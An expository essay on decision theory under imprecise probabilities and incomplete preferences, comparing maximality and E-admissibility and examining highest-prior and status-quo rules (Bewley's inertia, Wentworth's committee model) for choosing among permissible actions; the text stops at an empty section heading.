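# Choosing the default or highest-prior action when a decision rule permits several

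## Decision rules that permit more than one action

Expected-utility maximisation, the standard rule in decision theory, scores each available action using the agent's beliefs and values. It requires the action with the highest score, so it permits more than one action only when there is a tie for first place. Several rival rules are weaker, excluding some actions but leaving two or more permissible. These rules matter mainly for agents whose evidence is too thin to support exact probabilities or whose values do not rank every pair of outcomes. One way to complete such a rule is to choose the most "default" permissible action, meaning either the one that leaves things as they are or the one the agent gave the most weight before evaluating any of them.

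### From one probability function to a credal set

Suppose an agent faces a menu, which is the set of actions available in one decision. What each action brings about depends on which of several states of the world is the true one. A utility function u(a, s) gives the worth of action a in state s, and a probability function p gives the agent's degree of belief in each state. The expected utility of an action is the sum of its utilities, each weighted by the probability of its state:

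EU(a, p) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s), summed over all states s.

Expected-utility maximisation permits whatever scores highest on this measure.

Maximising expected utility requires an exact probability, and agents often have no grounds for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of the proposition that global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. If 0.75 is a reasonable degree of belief in it, it is hard to say why 0.7497 would not be. Choices sometimes depend on such small differences. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, considers a coin about which the agent knows only that the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Option 1 pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, option 2 pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails, and option 3 pays 3 on heads and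 2 on tails. Option 2 has the highest expected utility if the probability of heads is below 2/5, option 3 if it is between 2/5 and 2/3, and option 1 if it is above 2/3. The range from 0.28 to 0.70 includes values in all three intervals, so an agent who insists on maximising expected utility must choose an option by picking a probability that the evidence does not support over nearby values.

The usual alternative is to represent the agent's beliefs by a credal set, which contains every probability function that the agent's evidence leaves open. For the coin, these are the functions that give heads a probability from 0.28 to 0.70. Philosophers often picture the set as a committee whose members each have exact opinions, with the agent's beliefs being those of the committee as a whole. An action then has an expected utility for each function in the set, and so usually a range of expected utilities.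 Bradley points out in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015) that an agent can no longer simply choose the action with the highest expected utility, because the ranges of two actions may overlap.

For example, an agent can still draw conclusions when an event H has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and three actions are available, with payoffs in units of utility.

| Action | Payoff if H | Payoff otherwise | Expected utility if H has probability p | Range |
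|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bet | 20 | 0 | 20p | 6 to 14 |
| Bet+ | 21 | 1 | 20p + 1 | 7 to 15 |

The expected utility ranges of Bet and Bet+ overlap almost entirely, but Bet+ is worth exactly 1 more than Bet whatever the probability of H. One action dominates another when it has higher expected utility under every probability function p in the credal set (EU(a, p) > EU(b, p) for every p), so Bet+ dominates Bet. Keep neither dominates nor is dominated by either bet. It has higher expected utility than Bet when the probability of H is below 0.5 and lower when it is above 0.5. For Bet+, the crossing point is 0.45. Both points lie inside the range that the evidence leaves open.

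Dominance has to be checked under each probability function separately. Interval dominance, a cruder test that Troffaes discusses, excludes an action only if its highest expected utility is lower than another action's lowest. That test would not exclude Bet, because Bet's highest expected utility, 14, is above each alternative's lowest. The test doesn't account for how the expected utilities of Bet and Bet+ rise and fall together.

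### Maximality and E-admissibility

Two rules turn these comparisons into a permissible set, the set of actions on a menu that the rule does not exclude. Maximality permits every action that no single available alternative dominates. E-admissibility permits every action that maximises expected utility under at least one function in the credal set. Troffaes traces E-admissibility to the statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Isaac Levi, and takes his account of maximality from the statistician Peter Walley. Written out, in a form close to the one that De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, uses, the definitions look nearly alike:

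- Maximality: a is permissible if, for every alternative b on the menu, there is some p in the credal set with EU(a, p) ≥ EU(b, p).
- E-admissibility: a is permissible if there is some p in the credal set such that, for every alternative b on the menu, EU(a, p) ≥ EU(b, p).

Maximality permits an action if, for each rival, some probability function in the credal set gives the action at least as much expected utility as that rival. That function may differ from rival to rival. E-admissibility requires a single function under which the action does at least as well as every rival, so it permits only actions that maximality also permits, and sometimes fewer. When the credal set holds a single function, both rules reduce to expected-utility maximisation. Troffaes adds that both permissible sets can shrink but not grow as the agent's beliefs become more determinate, and that the two rules agree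 on every menu of two actions.

Maximality and E-admissibility can permit different options when a menu has three or more. Troffaes's coin example includes an option 5 that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. Option 5 is maximal because no single alternative has a higher expected payoff at every probability of heads. Option 2's expected payoff is below 2.35 when heads is likely, option 1's when heads is unlikely, and option 3's when the probability of heads is below 0.35. But option 5 is not E-admissible, because at every probability some alternative has a higher expected payoff, option 2 at the lower end and option 3 above 0.35.

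It is disputed which verdict is right. Troffaes leans towards excluding option 5, because it is dominated by a mixture that takes option 2 with a chance of 20% and option 3 with a chance of 80%, which has an expected payoff of 2.4 on either heads or tails. No mixture can dominate an E-admissible action in this way. Bradley is not persuaded by this kind of argument. He replies that if the mixture is available, maximality excludes option 5 too, and if it is not, it is unclear why an unavailable action should count against an available one. He prefers maximality, partly because of a case with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first wins £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails, and the second does the reverse. E-admissibility permits an agent to refuse either bet when it is the only one on offer, but not to refuse both when both are on offer, since at any probability at least one of them has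 a positive expected value. Bradley finds it odd that refusing is permissible when compared with each bet separately but not when compared with both together. Neither argument seems decisive. The dispute does not affect the example of Keep, Bet and Bet+, where both rules permit Keep and Bet+ and exclude Bet when all three actions are available.

### Gaps that a small improvement does not close

An agent who may take either Keep or Bet is not facing a tie, though people naturally describe it as one. This distinction affects all the later discussion of tie-breaking.

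By contrast, an agent who is certain that the probability of H is exactly 0.5 values Keep and Bet at 10 each. This agent is indifferent in the decision theorist's sense, which means it holds the two to be equally preferable. Adding 1 to both payoffs of Bet gives Bet+, which is worth 11, so the agent prefers Bet+ to Keep. An agent with the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7 also has no preference between Keep and Bet. It prefers Bet+ to Bet, but still has no preference between Keep and Bet+. A lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one of the options is called a preferential gap. The small-improvement test consists of improving one option slightly to see whether a preference appears.

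Only small improvements have this result. Raising both payoffs of Bet by more than 4 would lift its worst expected utility above 10, so Bet would dominate Keep. Lowering both by more than 4 would bring its best expected utility below 10, so Keep would dominate Bet. Neither action dominates the other within the 8-unit range between those limits, whereas indifference would hold at only a single point.

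The test also shows that choices can distinguish a gap from indifference, which answers a sceptic who holds that choices reveal preferences and that talk of gaps adds nothing to talk of indifference. A single choice of Keep over Bet looks the same in both cases, but a pattern of choices may differ. An agent who is indifferent between Keep and Bet, and who prefers Bet+ to Bet, must take Bet+ over Keep every time, whereas an agent with a gap may take either.

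Incomplete preferences, like imprecise probabilities, can leave gaps in an agent's ranking of actions. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe an agent who can save either a mother or a father from certain death, but not both, and has no preference between the two. The agent then remembers that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims, which would be available only if the mother died. The counselling is worth having, but it doesn't settle whom to save. They find the same structure in a trivial choice between bowling and a picnic, which remains unsettled after the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents. In both cases, the agent knows what each action will lead to but lacks a complete ranking of the outcomes.

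A gap can also result from a procedure for combining several criteria. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) give a model in which one alternative counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two criteria out of three, unless it falls behind by 2 or more on any of them. If two alternatives score (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0), the first does better on only one criterion, and the second does better on two but is vetoed because it falls behind by 2 on the third. Neither counts as at least as good as the other, even though no fact about the world is uncertain. Having several criteria does not guarantee a gap, however. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) compares a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges with one of 1 apple and 7 oranges, and a consumer may well be exactly indifferent between them. Whether there is a gap depends on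 the consumer's preferences over the bundles, not on the difference in kind between apples and oranges.

Not everyone accepts that the small-improvement test reveals real gaps in value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reviews the objections, using Joseph Raz's case of a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. One career may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, without the person knowing which. It may be vague which relation holds, as it is vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Or the careers may stand in what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls parity, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. These are disputes about value, and whichever side is right, an agent can lack a preference and still have to choose without a ranking.

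Bales and colleagues find it very plausible that rationality requires agents with incomplete preferences to choose a maximal option, one that is not worse than any other, when they have no uncertainty about outcomes. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes this requirement from optimisation, which requires an option at least as good as every other. Incomplete preferences can make optimisation impossible. If the only two options are incomparable, neither is at least as good as the other, but both are maximal, so the agent may choose either.

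### What it means for an action to be permissible

A set of several permissible actions can be read in two ways. On what Bradley calls the strong reading, the actions are tied for best, and the agent should be equally happy with any of them. On the weak reading, the rule rejects every action outside the set for a fault not found in those inside it. Bradley gives the example of a rule that rejects any dish on a restaurant menu if it contains meat. The remaining dishes have passed that one test, which does not show that they are equally good.

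The strong reading, that all permissible actions are equally good, is correct with a single probability function, because they all have the same, highest, expected utility. It can fail with a credal set. For example, Keep and Bet are both permissible when they are the only actions on the menu. If they were therefore equally good, Bet+, which is better than Bet, would also be better than Keep, and adding it to the menu would exclude both Keep and Bet. But it excludes only Bet. Bradley gives an example with the same structure and treats it as an ordinary feature of choice with imprecise beliefs, where permissible actions can be good in different ways without being equal on any single scale.

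Some permissible actions look hard to defend. Bradley imagines a coin whose probability of heads might be anything from 0 to 1. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a tiny sum whatever happens. The second looks like a poor choice, but it comes out ahead by the tiny sum if the coin can never land heads, so both maximality and E-admissibility permit it. Bradley concludes that avoiding dominated actions is necessary but not sufficient for rational choice, and he suspects that no rule for imprecise probabilities can support the strong reading. De Bock also has the weak reading in mind, on which the permitted actions are incomparable given the available information and the agent has not yet chosen any of them.

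The weak reading seems better for both maximality and E-admissibility, and it makes the choice from a permissible set matter more than the word "tie-breaking" suggests. When two actions tie exactly, the agent loses nothing in expectation by taking either. But the expected difference between Keep and Bet+ ranges from 3 in favour of Keep, if the probability of H is 0.3, to 5 in favour of Bet+, if it is 0.7. Under almost every function in the credal set, one of the two is a mistake, and the agent's beliefs do not settle which.

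Some critics, including Jon Williamson, have argued that this kind of incomparability leads to paralysis and so counts against imprecise beliefs altogether. Defenders reply that credal sets were adopted partly to represent incomparable prospects. That reply may save the model of belief, but it leaves the agent without an action, which further criteria can supply. Levi, for instance, chose among E-admissible actions by comparing their worst expected utilities, which in the example favours Keep, with 10 against 7. Comparing their best expected utilities would favour Bet+, with 15 against 10. Both criteria reuse the same expected utilities and give some probability functions more weight than others. A highest-prior rule would instead choose by the weight an action had before evaluation, and a status-quo rule by whether the action keeps what the agent already has.

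When a decision rule permits several actions, the agent still has to choose one. A policy specifies exactly one action for each situation the agent may face. When Keep, Bet and Bet+ are all available, maximality permits both a policy that chooses Keep and one that chooses Bet+. The number of permitted policies multiplies with the number of situations. If the rule permits two actions in each of ten unrelated decisions, it permits 1,024 different policies and provides no way to choose among them.

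## The proposal to take the most default permissible action

An agent whose decision rule permits several actions can complete the rule by taking the most default of them. This proposal has two versions. The economist Truman Bewley developed the older one, which favors the status quo, at length in the 1980s. A critic of permissive rules suggested the other, which favors the action with the highest prior, in a few lines of an online discussion in 2024.

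### The 2024 discussion of maximality

In July 2024 Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends imprecise beliefs, asked readers of an internet forum why some of them reject maximality. He wanted to hear from people who thought beliefs should be precise and from people who accepted imprecise beliefs but would not use maximality to act on them.

Kaarel, a participant who favours expected-utility maximisation, appealed to theorems that support that rule, such as the complete class theorem. Kaarel also objected that people who propose alternatives often talk about default actions, permissibility and preferential gaps, and found all three notions unprincipled and hard to make sense of in practice. DiGiovanni replied, correctly, that maximality makes no reference to default actions, since its definition mentions only a menu, a utility function and a credal set. He also thought permissibility and preferential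 gaps were quite principled. In his view, he should strictly prefer one action to another only if he is justified in holding beliefs on which he expects it to do better.

Kaarel brought up defaults because a rule that permits several actions doesn't settle which one the agent will take. One reasonable attempt to specify this is to say that the agent takes the most default permissible action, or more precisely, that it has a prior over actions and chooses the permissible one with the highest prior. Kaarel was happy to drop the point if DiGiovanni could get from his rule to a policy without any notion of a default. Kaarel was criticising DiGiovanni's theory and suggested the highest-prior rule only as a way to complete it, not as a better rule than maximising expected utility.

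DiGiovanni's own method for choosing among permissible actions doesn't use defaults. He first excludes dominated actions. The rest are permissible only in the sense that he hasn't yet found a reason to exclude them. If he has time, he looks for further principles of rational choice to narrow the set, and when he runs out of principles, he just picks one of the remaining actions. He regards expected-utility maximisation as a special case of this procedure, in which the first step usually leaves only one action, so people don't notice that there was a permissible set.

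A default could enter DiGiovanni's procedure at either of two places. It could be one of the principles that narrow the set of permissible actions, which would require an argument that default actions are in some way better. Or it could be a way of picking from the set that remains, in which case it needs only to be convenient and harmless. Kaarel's wording suggests the second role. But the procedure gives no answer until the search for principles ends, and two people who follow it conscientiously may stop with different sets and pick different actions. The highest-prior rule gives an answer straight away, which is its main attraction to anyone who wants to know what the agent will do.

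### The highest-prior rule on one menu

Let M be a menu and P(M) its permissible set. The prior is a weight given to each action before the agent evaluates any of them. It might record the agent's habits, for instance, or what most people do in the same position. The highest-prior rule is then:

c(M) = the action in P(M) with the highest prior.

Suppose the agent chooses among Keep, Bet and Bet+, which have priors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The event H still has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7.

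| Action | Prior | Range of expected utility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.3 | 10 | Permissible, chosen |
| Bet | 0.5 | 6 to 14 | Excluded, because Bet+ dominates it |
| Bet+ | 0.2 | 7 to 15 | Permissible, not chosen |

Bet has the highest prior of the three actions, but it is not permissible. Keep and Bet+ are permissible, and the agent takes Keep because it has the higher prior of the two. If the agent instead took its most default action first and evaluated afterwards, it would end up with Bet, the only one of the three that its beliefs and values clearly count against.

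The agent can also find the most default permissible action without working out the whole permissible set. It checks actions from highest prior to lowest and stops at the first one that no alternative dominates. Here it rejects Bet and stops at Keep, without checking whether Bet+ is itself permissible.

Only the order of the priors affects the choice. Keep would still win with a prior of 0.49 against 0.01 for Bet+, and it would lose with 0.24 against 0.26. The sizes of the payoffs make no difference either, as long as the same actions remain permissible. If both payoffs of Bet+ rise by 2.9, its expected utility runs from 9.9 to 17.9, which falls just short of dominating Keep, so the agent still takes Keep. That choice is better by 0.1 at one end of the credal set and worse by 7.9 at the other. This problem doesn't arise for a rule that only breaks exact ties, because tied actions have the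 same expected utility. Insensitivity to the sizes of the payoffs seems to be the most uncomfortable feature of the proposal, though Bewley's version shares it.

### What the rule needs in order to give one policy

The formula returns a single action only if one permissible action has a higher prior than all the others. If Keep and Bet+ both had a prior of 0.25, the rule would return both, and the agent would still have to choose between them. If an agent gives every action the same prior, the rule never narrows the set of permissible actions. A backup ranking, such as alphabetical order, would break ties, but the ranking would then determine the choice. The rule can also fail on menus with infinitely many actions, because each action may have a prior of zero, or there may be no highest prior.

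Every available action also needs a prior, including actions that the agent has never thought of. Giving an unfamiliar action a prior of zero has odd results. Suppose a new action that pays 12 whatever happens becomes available. It dominates Keep, which pays 10, but neither it nor Bet+ dominates the other, so the permissible set is now the new action and Bet+. With a prior of zero for the new action, the rule selects Bet+, so offering the agent a safe 12 makes it switch from a safe 10 to a gamble. A sensible prior would presumably give the new action some of the weight of the similar action it replaces, but the rule doesn't provide for that.

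Finally, the agent has to decide whether to apply the rule to each action as the choice arises or once, at the start, to whole plans. Suppose it will choose between A and B twice, and all four plans are permissible. The plan of taking A both times has a prior of 0.4, B then A has 0.35, B both times has 0.25, and A then B has zero. If the agent applies the rule to whole plans, it takes A both times. If it applies the rule one step at a time, it starts with B, because the plans that begin with B have a combined prior of 0.6, and then takes A. The two methods agree if each plan's prior is the product of separate priors for its steps, but habits and customs often link one step to the next.

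The prior may also change over time. If each choice makes the agent more inclined to repeat it, a few occasions when Keep is unavailable could raise the prior of Bet+ above that of Keep. An agent that uses the rule to settle on a policy in advance must therefore specify which date's prior counts. Once it has also decided how to handle ties and unfamiliar actions, it has a picking strategy, which selects one action from every menu it might face. With ten unrelated decisions and two permissible actions in each, that leaves one policy out of 1,024.

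### Bewley's inertia assumption

The status-quo rule requires an agent to keep what it has unless an alternative dominates it. Its fullest statement is in Bewley (2002), *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated as a discussion paper in 1986. Bewley wanted to make precise Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. He drops the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to be able to compare every two gambles. The agent's beliefs are then represented by a credal set, and it prefers one gamble to another only if the first dominates the second. This leaves the choice between incomparable gambles arbitrary, so Bewley adds an inertia assumption, which says that the agent stays with the status quo unless it prefers an alternative.

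Bewley's main evidence for inertia comes from economic life. People often disagree about business decisions, but outside casinos and racetracks they seldom bet with each other on the results. Suppose one person thinks that the probability of an event lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and another thinks that it lies between 0.5 and 0.7. If they instead had single probabilities, say 0.5 and 0.6, there would be a price at which both expected to gain by betting. With the two ranges, no price makes the bet favourable to both of them under every distribution they consider. But incomplete preferences alone would still permit each of them to trade or not at a price of, say, 0.55 for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, so the inertia assumption is needed to predict that they will not bet.

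Bewley treats inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. He writes that it would be equally rational to choose something incomparable with the initial position. He also finds it surprisingly hard to say what the status quo is. Decision theorists usually imagine a person choosing a plan for a whole lifetime at the outset, and such a person has no obvious initial position. Bewley offers three answers.

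In the first, the status quo is what the person was already planning to do. When an opportunity arises that he had given no chance of arising, he changes his plan only if the new plan dominates the old one in the changed situation. The default is a course of action and need not involve possessions. For example, a person who has planned to sell his house keeps to the default by selling it.

In the second version, the person can foresee new opportunities. Each period brings some actions that were not available before, and the option of ignoring them. The person chooses a plan at the outset, under which they take a new opportunity only if taking it dominates ignoring it, judged from the moment it arises. Bewley proves that some undominated plan has this property if the opportunities are independent in a sense he defines. Without independence there may be no such plan, and then the person cannot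 both respect inertia and avoid dominated plans.

The third version is looser, and Bewley thinks it is probably the one to use in applications. If a person has no plan for dealing with a new alternative, he takes it up only if doing so looks better than ignoring it when he learns of it. Bewley gives an example in which this rule leaves a person worse off than he could have been. The person will earn either 3 or 5 units in the future and thinks the probability of the lower income is between 1/6 and 1/3. He borrows 2 units to spend now, which is an undominated plan if he ignores the possibility of insurance. An insurer then offers him 2 units if his income is low in exchange for 1 if it is high. Buying some insurance would make him worse off in expectation if the probability of a low income is 1/6, so inertia leads him to decline. But if he had thought of the offer earlier and given it any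 chance, he could have borrowed slightly more and planned to buy a little insurance if it became available. That plan has higher expected utility under every probability in his range.

So Bewley concludes that it is not rational to ignore the insurance, however unlikely it seemed. He defends the loose version by arguing that nobody can imagine every contingency, and that this limits planning more than a lack of computing power does. A wise person with only approximate plans might well show inertia, because he then has to change them less often. Bewley adds that there seems to be little more to say. He treats the status-quo rule much as Kaarel treated the highest-prior rule, as reasonable but not required by the theory.

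### A committee whose members can veto a change

In 2019 John Wentworth, who studies when a system can be modelled as an agent, reached a similar rule in a different way. He described a system with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have complete preferences. The committee stays in its current state unless every member agrees to a change.

A later post by Wentworth, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), gives an example in which John and David share a pizza and receive offers to trade it for another.

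| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David would both exchange mushroom for pepperoni. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni or back to mushroom. The pair keep any anchovy pizza they have, but never trade either of the others for one. No utility function over toppings can describe this behaviour if it treats a lack of preference as a tie. Mushroom would have to tie with anchovy and anchovy with pepperoni, so mushroom would tie with pepperoni, but both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

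The model also applies to imprecise beliefs if the committee members agree about values but differ about probabilities. For Keep, Bet and Bet+, two members are enough, one who gives H a probability of 0.3 and one who gives it 0.7. The difference in expected utility between any two of these actions is linear in the probability of H, so if both members favour a change, it also has higher expected utility at every probability between theirs. Both would exchange Bet for Bet+. The first would veto a change from Keep to Bet+, and the second would veto a change from Bet+ to Keep.

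Wentworth's model and Bewley's theory can produce the same behaviour but explain it differently. For Bewley, an agent that exchanges Keep for Bet+ without a reason is not irrational, but only fails to show inertia. In Wentworth's committee model, the agent cannot make this exchange, because having no preference between two options means staying with the current one. The model therefore explains inertia in systems that work by mutual veto, such as a partnership or a legislature with several chambers. It is less informative about a single person with vague beliefs, who has no procedure that stops him from switching. Wentworth later withdrew the claim that such a committee need not follow a dominated strategy.

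### A default that moves with the agent

The two versions of the proposal can select the same action on one occasion and different actions later, because acting changes the status quo but not a fixed prior. The difference appears when agents with different holdings face the menu of Keep, Bet and Bet+, with the same priors as before. Here Keep names the action that pays 10 for certain, whatever the agent currently holds.

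| The agent already holds | Status-quo rule | Highest-prior rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Bet | Bet+ | Keep |
| Bet+ | Bet+ | Keep |

An agent that holds Bet and follows the status-quo rule moves to Bet+, which dominates Bet, and then stays there. Keep is permissible throughout, but the agent never moves to it because it dominates neither bet. Two agents with the same beliefs, values and menu can therefore choose differently under the status-quo rule if they start with different options, whereas history makes no difference under the highest-prior rule.

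Whether the default moves also depends on which version of Bewley's inertia applies. When opportunities come as a surprise, he notes, each alternative the person accepts becomes the initial point for the next comparison. When opportunities are foreseen and independent, the default need not move, because the person always compares using an opportunity with leaving it alone.

The status-quo rule also doesn't always determine which option to take. Suppose the agent holds Bet and someone offers it both Bet+ and a third bet that pays 23 if H happens and nothing otherwise. Both offers dominate Bet. But the third bet has a lower expected utility than Bet+ when the probability of H is below 1/3 and a higher one when it is above, so neither dominates the other. The rule requires the agent to give up Bet but doesn't determine which offer it should take. Bewley makes the same point with a diagram in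 which a range of options improves on the initial position. Two people with the same preferences may settle on different options in that range, and inertia then keeps each of them there. The rule also doesn't pick an option for an agent that holds nothing that counts as a status quo, unless declining everything is one of its options. The highest-prior rule picks an option in both cases, provided that the necessary priors are available.

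### Other ways to choose from a permissible set

Taking the default is only one way to choose among permissible actions. The main alternatives give different results on the menu of Keep, Bet and Bet+, where Keep and Bet+ are permissible.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary picking | Either action |
| Even randomisation | Each with probability 0.5 |
| Sampling from the prior, restricted to permissible actions | Keep with probability 0.6, Bet+ with probability 0.4 |
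| Highest worst-case expected utility | Keep |
| Lowest worst-case regret | Bet+ |

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in 1977. A person chooses when she takes one alternative because she prefers it. She picks when she is strictly indifferent between the alternatives and takes one anyway, as a shopper does with identical cans of soup. Most people can do this without any rule. The definition doesn't quite fit the choice between Keep and Bet+, because an agent with a preferential gap is not indifferent. Still, if the agent has no further reason to take one rather than the other, what it does looks much more like picking than choosing. Arbitrary picking requires little of the agent, but an observer can't predict which action the agent will take, and the agent may act differently tomorrow.

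Randomising replaces this vagueness with known probabilities, and it lowers the worst expected loss further than any single action can. Keep can fall short of Bet+ by as much as 5 units in expectation, and Bet+ can fall short of Keep by as much as 3. Tossing a fair coin between them reduces the worst expected loss to 2.5, and taking Bet+ with a probability of 5/8 reduces it to 1.875. These figures apply only before the toss. Afterwards, the agent has one of the two actions and faces the same possible losses as if it had picked that action without randomising.

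Kaarel thought that randomising could explain away some of the cases that people use to argue for preferential gaps. Suppose someone moving abroad can take either a Fabergé egg or a wedding album, finds them hard to compare, and is content to toss a coin. She then remembers that the egg has 10 dollars inside, and is still content to toss a coin. This looks like a gap, since the small improvement did not create a preference. But someone trying to maximise expected utility might do the same, because she thinks more thought isn't worth the effort and tossing a coin is a good general policy for hard comparisons. This explanation works well when thinking longer would settle the matter, but less well for an agent that has thought as long as it likes and still has a credal set that runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

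Sampling from the prior is the most similar alternative to the highest-prior rule. The agent discards Bet and divides the remaining priors, 0.3 and 0.2, by their total of 0.5. Unlike the highest-prior rule, sampling preserves some of the information in the size of the priors, so if Keep's prior is only slightly higher, the agent chooses Keep only slightly more often. Someone who wants a permissive agent to keep acting roughly as it did before might prefer this method. But it makes the agent's behaviour vary from one occasion to the next, so anyone who wants to know exactly what the agent will do has reason to take the highest prior.

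Isaac Levi's method uses the agent's utilities a second time instead of a prior. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) holds that a rational agent must choose an E-admissible option, and that if several are available it may apply a secondary criterion such as security, which compares their worst expected utilities. He illustrates this with two gambles on a proposition whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The first gamble wins 55 if the proposition is true and loses 45 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. The agent can also decline both. Declining has by far the best worst case, but it is not E-admissible, since at every probability at least one gamble has a positive expected value. The agent can therefore use security only to compare the two gambles, and because the worst case for each is a loss of 45, it must break the tie in some other way.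 If the agent applied security to the maximal options instead, as Walley allows, it would decline.

Levi argues that by the time an agent considers security, it has already got all the guidance its beliefs can give. He therefore treats security as expressing a further part of the agent's goals and values, not pessimism about the probabilities. He does not require anyone to use security and accepts that other secondary criteria might serve. A default could be one of them, but his account suits the status-quo rule better than the highest-prior rule. A person may well value keeping what she has, whereas a high prior may reflect only what she usually does, which she need not value.

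Maximality can return anything from one action to the whole menu, and a person with a long menu may not have the time or attention to go through what is left. The most recent alternative comes from *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024), which proposes rules that return at most k actions, where the decision maker sets k in advance. An action's regret is the most that the agent could gain in expectation, under any function in the credal set, by taking another action instead. When k is 1, the rules return the action with the smallest regret. Keep has a regret of 5 and Bet+ has a regret of 3, so they return Bet+. If someone added 2.9 to both payoffs of Bet+, the figures would be 7.9 and 0.1, and the case for Bet+ would be much stronger, but the change would not affect which action the highest-prior rule selects.

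Nakharutai and colleagues prove that the single action returned when k is 1 is always maximal. When k is larger, the rules can also return actions that are not maximal. In one example, only two of six actions are maximal, and one of the rules, with k set to 3, returns both of them together with a dominated action. The best single action also need not belong to the best pair. In another example, the rules return a middling action that yields 5, 4 or 3 depending on the state when they may return only one action, but two more specialised actions when they may return two. This makes sense for rules meant to give a person a good shortlist, but it is less suitable for completing a policy. Some arbitrariness also remains, because the rules choose at random between sets that do equally well.

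### Reasons for using a default

Someone convinced that regret or security should guide action has little use for a default. The case for a default has to rest on advantages that don't depend on the default being the better action. The most likely ones are that it makes the agent predictable, saves deliberation and avoids needless change, though these don't all support the same version of the proposal.

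Predictability gives some support to both the status-quo rule and the highest-prior rule. Bewley admits that his theory cannot predict decisions from preferences alone, and he says that its testable predictions come largely from inertia. An observer who knows what an agent is doing now, along with its credal set and utilities, can predict that it will turn down every offer that does not dominate the status quo. The observer does not need to know the agent's prior, which is often hidden. But the prediction weakens when several offers dominate the status quo, and predicting a distant choice requires knowing every offer the agent will receive before then. A fixed prior avoids both difficulties if the observer knows it. The highest-prior rule is therefore more predictable for an agent that announces its ranking of actions in advance, and the status-quo rule is more predictable when observers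 can see only the agent's current course.

Both versions leave the agent with the hardest part of the work, which weakens the argument from deliberation. Before it can fall back on a default, the agent has to check whether any alternative is better under every function in its credal set. Kaarel made a similar objection to maximality itself. Limited computing power is one of the best reasons to accept an action that is merely fine, but having to check every probability distribution in a set does nothing to relieve that limit. A default does save the agent from searching for further principles after the check. The status-quo rule saves somewhat more, since the agent only has to compare each offer with what it already has, and can dismiss most offers as they arrive without ranking them against one another. As the insurance example shows, an agent that saves effort by not considering possible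 offers at all may end up with a plan that it could have improved by its own standards.

The wish to avoid needless change supports only the status-quo rule. An agent that holds Bet+ and follows the highest-prior rule gives it up for Keep, although neither dominates the other. If its prior has just shifted, it may give up Keep too, for no better reason. Changes of plan take time and disappoint people who were relying on the old plan, and the status-quo rule avoids changes that bring no clear improvement. But an agent that can estimate these losses should already have included them in its utilities. If moving from Bet to Bet+ loses 1 unit, the move is no longer an improvement, and the agent has a reason to stay put under any decision rule. A separate preference for the status quo is most useful where the losses from change are real but too diffuse to estimate. A fixed prior helps there only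 if it happens to favour what the agent is already doing.

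## What makes an action the default, and how much that decides

Both versions of the proposal need a default action, but neither makes clear what makes an action the default. Kaarel mentioned a prior over actions without explaining where it comes from, and Bewley found the status quo surprisingly hard to define. "Default" has at least five ordinary meanings, which can pick out five different actions in a single decision.

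### Five meanings of "default"

Suppose an office's standing order for coffee renews every January unless the manager cancels it. The supplier delivers 10 kg a month under the current order and will deliver 12 kg under the renewed one. The manager doesn't know how many staff will come in next year, and her credal set is wide enough that all five actions in the table are permissible.

| Meaning of "default" | What the manager does |
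|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Lets the order renew at 12 kg |
| Keeping the present state of affairs | Asks the supplier to stay at 10 kg |
| Following her own habit | Cancels, as she has with every other order at its first renewal |
| Doing what similar agents do most often | Moves to another supplier, as most offices of this size do |
| Following a designer's ranking | Cuts the order to 8 kg, because head office's purchasing guide lists that option first |

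Doing nothing usually keeps things as they are, so people tend to treat the two as the same, but they differ when things would change by themselves, such as when an order renews on new terms. The status quo can also be described in more than one way. If the price per kilo has gone up, the manager can keep buying the same quantity or keep spending the same amount, but not both. In one of Bewley's accounts, the status quo is whatever a person was already planning to do, so the manager's status quo depends on what she was planning in December.

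If the default means doing nothing or keeping things as they are, it identifies at most one action, with no second choice if that action is dominated. Habits, the frequency of actions among similar agents, and a designer's ranking can each order all the available actions, so only these three can serve as a prior in Kaarel's sense, but each has its own difficulty. Frequency depends on which agents count as similar. For example, most offices of the same size may change supplier while most offices in the same city don't. A designer's ranking is definite, but the designer needs some basis for it.

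Habit is the most natural source of a prior, but the rule becomes circular if the prior is the manager's own forecast of what she will do. If she gives cancelling a probability of 0.6, the rule has her cancel, but it would have had her renew if she had given renewing that probability. Either forecast would come true because she made it, and the rule doesn't favour one over the other. The prior therefore has to come from something the rule does not affect, such as her choices before she adopted the rule.

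### How the choice depends on the description of the actions

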